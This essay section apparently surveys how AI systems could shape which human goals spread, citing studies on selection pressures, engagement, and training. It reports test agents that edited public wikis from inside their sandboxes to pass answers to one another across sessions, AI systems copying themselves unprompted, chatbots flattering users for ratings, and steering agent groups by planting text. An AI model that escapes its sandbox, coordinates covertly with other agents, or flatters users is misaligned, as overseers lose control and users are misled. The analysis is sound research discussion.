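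*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) is named for a process in which AI systems gradually take over how communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell. People may not notice this the way they would notice losing a job, because someone whose wants have changed may be content.

Sahoo's premise that culture shapes what people want is well supported. But people may still recognise a bad change, since they often criticise one part of their culture using values they learned from another. The claim that they can't is also hard to test, because contented people would look the same whether AI systems had captured their culture or served them well.

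Sahoo proposes an index that would combine the share of attention that goes to human-made works, the share of recommendations that people control, the share of social time people spend with one another, and the diversity of what AI systems produce. The index wouldn't rely on people's own judgement, but it would measure who makes and distributes culture rather than what people want. A village where everyone asked chatbots how to pursue their grandparents' goals would score badly, even though its goals hadn't changed.

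### What each kind of selection would favour

Even if harm to people no longer filtered goals, other pressures would. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Alignment by Socialization* that people already select among AI systems when they train and use them. Developers keep the versions that earn rewards, customers give the next job to a system that did the last one well, and platforms cut off systems that break their rules. Nobody has measured which goals these pressures favour, but the incentives suggest some answers.

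Developers have most reason to favour goals that they can describe in a document, defend in public and check in a test. "Learn a skill that others need" would easily meet all three conditions. The aunt's wish to win the prize her father used to win would also be easy to defend, but no developer would think of including it. Broad, respectable goals that resemble the developers' own are therefore the most likely to spread. A goal whose bad effects take ten years to appear could also pass the tests, because no test lasts that long.

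User ratings favour goals that feel good at the end of a conversation. If the girl with the chili plot hears that she would make a brilliant grower, she will probably rate that answer above an accurate estimate of her water bill. Ratings are therefore likely to help spread goals that users already partly hold, and to hinder goals that require a sacrifice now for a benefit much later.

Selecting AI systems for engagement, the time people spend with them, would favour goals that people never finish and can pursue by talking. Becoming one's best self, with daily conversations about progress, would spread more easily than planting a hedge. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to find and exploit people's weaknesses more efficiently than today's recommendation algorithms do. The pressure for engagement should depend on how a company earns money. A company that sells advertising earns more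 when people stay longer, while one that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the extra answers out of the same fee.

Commercial competition favours goals that people will pay for help with, so the wishes of rich customers count for more than those of poor farmers. It also still weeds out some goals that harm the people who hold them, because customers who go bankrupt or die stop paying. A company therefore has a reason to drop advice that quickly ruins its users, but much less reason to drop advice that harms their neighbours or grandchildren.

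This remaining filter depends on people having money to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and Kulveit and colleagues note that people can spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI systems took over most paid work and people had no other income, companies would lose less by neglecting people.

Regulation works best against goals whose harm lawmakers can name, such as a wish to starve oneself. A law against a gradual shift from family to career would be much harder to write. Sahoo suggests that companies should need permission before they release new kinds of AI systems that affect culture, and that the systems' output should meet a minimum level of diversity compared with what people produce. Such a minimum would help any uncommon goal. But if AI made human culture more uniform, the minimum would fall too, and Sahoo accepts that regulators would have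 to reset it. Governments also have their own interests and, like the landowner who praised contentment, might favour goals that make people easier to govern.

These pressures often conflict. A wish for a quiet life in the village might earn good ratings and break no law, but it would bring in little money and few conversations.

### What AI agents copy from one another

AI systems increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks over many steps, and these agents can read what other agents have written. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) is a field study of an unplanned case of this.

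In May and June 2026, OpenAI tested agents on timed questions that required looking up public statistics. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and remembered nothing after its test ended. The agents discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes. Although nobody had asked them to cooperate, they began leaving one another questions and answers there, so that an agent on its second question could prepare for its fourth.

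The researchers analysed 1,201 usernames that had edited pages about the test. Each agent chose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message. For each choice, its chance of picking an option was close to that option's share of what it could see. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs.

This is what the earlier sections called random copying, without any conformist bias. Random copying doesn't systematically favour useful or popular options, so whoever writes first has a large influence. But laboratory studies that De Marzo and colleagues cite found AI agents following majorities, so agents may copy differently in other settings.

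The agents also had habits that copying didn't remove. For a choice between two forms, A and B, the chance that an agent wrote A was

a + (1 − a − b) × ρ

where ρ is the share of A on the page, a is the chance of writing A after seeing only B, and b is the chance of writing B after seeing only A. The sum a + b averaged 0.09 for names that agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" for the fourth round of questions. It averaged 0.28 for habits such as capital letters, which the agents brought with them from training.

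Suppose goals followed the same rule, and agents left to themselves would recommend the city and the village equally often. Someone then fills a page with recommendations for the city, and each new group of agents reads only what the previous group wrote. After five groups, 81% of recommendations still favour the city if a + b is 0.09, but only 60% do if it is 0.28. Copying among agents would therefore favour whatever goal someone introduced first, especially where training had left the agents without a strong tendency of their own.

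The study measured names, wording and choice of page, so applying it to goals is speculative. The agents already had the same task, and we don't know whether any of them learned from the wiki to help others. The logs don't record what agents read, so an agent that read the notes and declined to join in would have left no trace. The result is more worrying for what agents tell one another to do than for their ultimate goals. De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone could steer such a group by writing on the right page, without access to the AI systems.

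### How much of this would be designed?

Training makes the spread of goals through AI more deliberate than in most human cultures. AI companies do something close to writing down which goals their systems should pass on, testing the results and correcting them. This is more like breeding plants than waiting for wild ones to evolve.

Biologists and AI researchers have debated how reassuring this comparison is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can copy themselves with variations that their copies inherit. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but that they had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and tests can easily miss rare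 failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so.

Their original article distinguished systems that humans breed from those that evolve in an open ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find this distinction useful but say regulators need measurable thresholds before they can apply it. The wiki episode shows how hard it may be to tell the two kinds of system apart. OpenAI had trained the agents, but they developed shared names and phrases in a place the company hadn't designed for them.

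The strongest case for deliberate training is that it can preserve how people balance competing aims. Brennan and colleagues model a large population of copies of an AI agent that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, people reward one of the two, and only the copies that chose it reproduce. If people reward the task 80% of the time, the population that grows fastest in the long run chooses the task 80% of the time and the rule 20%. A population that always chooses the task does well until people first reward the rule, and then dies out.

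Applied to goals, Brennan and colleagues' model implies that if people favoured advice to move to the city 80% of the time and advice to stay 20% of the time, selection would keep both kinds of advice. This is because the same judgement applies to every copy at once, so variety protects the population. If each copy were judged separately, always giving the more popular advice would do best. The training method in the earlier ratings example, by contrast, could turn a 60% preference into a 98% habit.

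Later training can also undo what an AI system has learned from people. Suppose that people have rewarded an agent for following a rule h times, and that it then enters a training environment that rewards only the task. After n rounds there, the chance that it breaks the rule is

(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

if it started with no leaning either way. With h at 100, the chance is about 1% at first and reaches 50% after 100 rounds. But if someone checks one decision per round, they will probably see a violation within 12 rounds. If 100 copies run at once, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks the rule in the first round. Deep training therefore delays a complete reversal much longer than it delays the first failure.

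In tests, small neural networks were much more likely to keep following a learned rule if they kept practising on all their past experience. These networks broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 rounds of task-only training per situation, while similar networks that learned only from the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds. Brennan and colleagues don't claim that large language models behave the same way, and they propose an experiment to find out.

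Their model also assumes that the agent can't influence its judges, but a chatbot may help create the preferences that later training preserves. Developers will probably have the least control over these slow effects on users, which ratings don't record, and over what agents learn from one another after training.

### Books don't bear costs either

People can stop using a system that gives bad advice, though this helps only if another system gives different advice. As one of Kulveit's readers noted, they can also see whether others who adopt an idea suffer for it, which restores some of the old filter. If the girl's cousin loses his savings on a chatbot's suggestion, she will be more careful. Watching others works when the harm comes soon, affects some people before others and has an obvious cause. It works poorly for goals that everyone adopts at about the same time, or whose harm falls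 on a later generation.

Human goals have also long spread through things that don't suffer the consequences of pursuing them. For example, people can learn to admire dying in battle from a book, or pick up career ambitions at a university that may lead them to forgo having children. In the example at the start of this section, a popular book could persuade 1% of people per round just as well as an AI system could. Readers of Kulveit's post raised social media as a more recent case. One thought mild versions of the threat were likely, but put the chance of a version that endangers humanity at about 10%, provided that people have AI advisers that do what they intend.

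These precedents show that goals have spread before through carriers that don't suffer the consequences, usually without disaster. But a book can't answer readers' objections, choose which readers to approach, or rewrite itself when they lose interest. Authors, teachers and publishers have to do that, and they live with some of the consequences. The comparison with books therefore becomes less reassuring as AI systems do more of this work.

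Some of Kulveit's critics think that AI systems would need extraordinary powers of persuasion to change people's goals against their interests. A reply in the same discussion cites the philosopher William MacAskill, who has used ordinary argument to persuade many people to give money and careers to unselfish causes. This is a fair point about how goals spread, but the example also shows that people can be glad of goals they adopted from a persuasive source.

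For now, AI systems also depend on people to build the chips, repair the data centres and pay the electricity bills, so a goal that ruined all of those people would eventually stop spreading through AI as well. This dependence protects engineers and paying customers better than it protects people whom no AI company depends on, such as a girl in a village.
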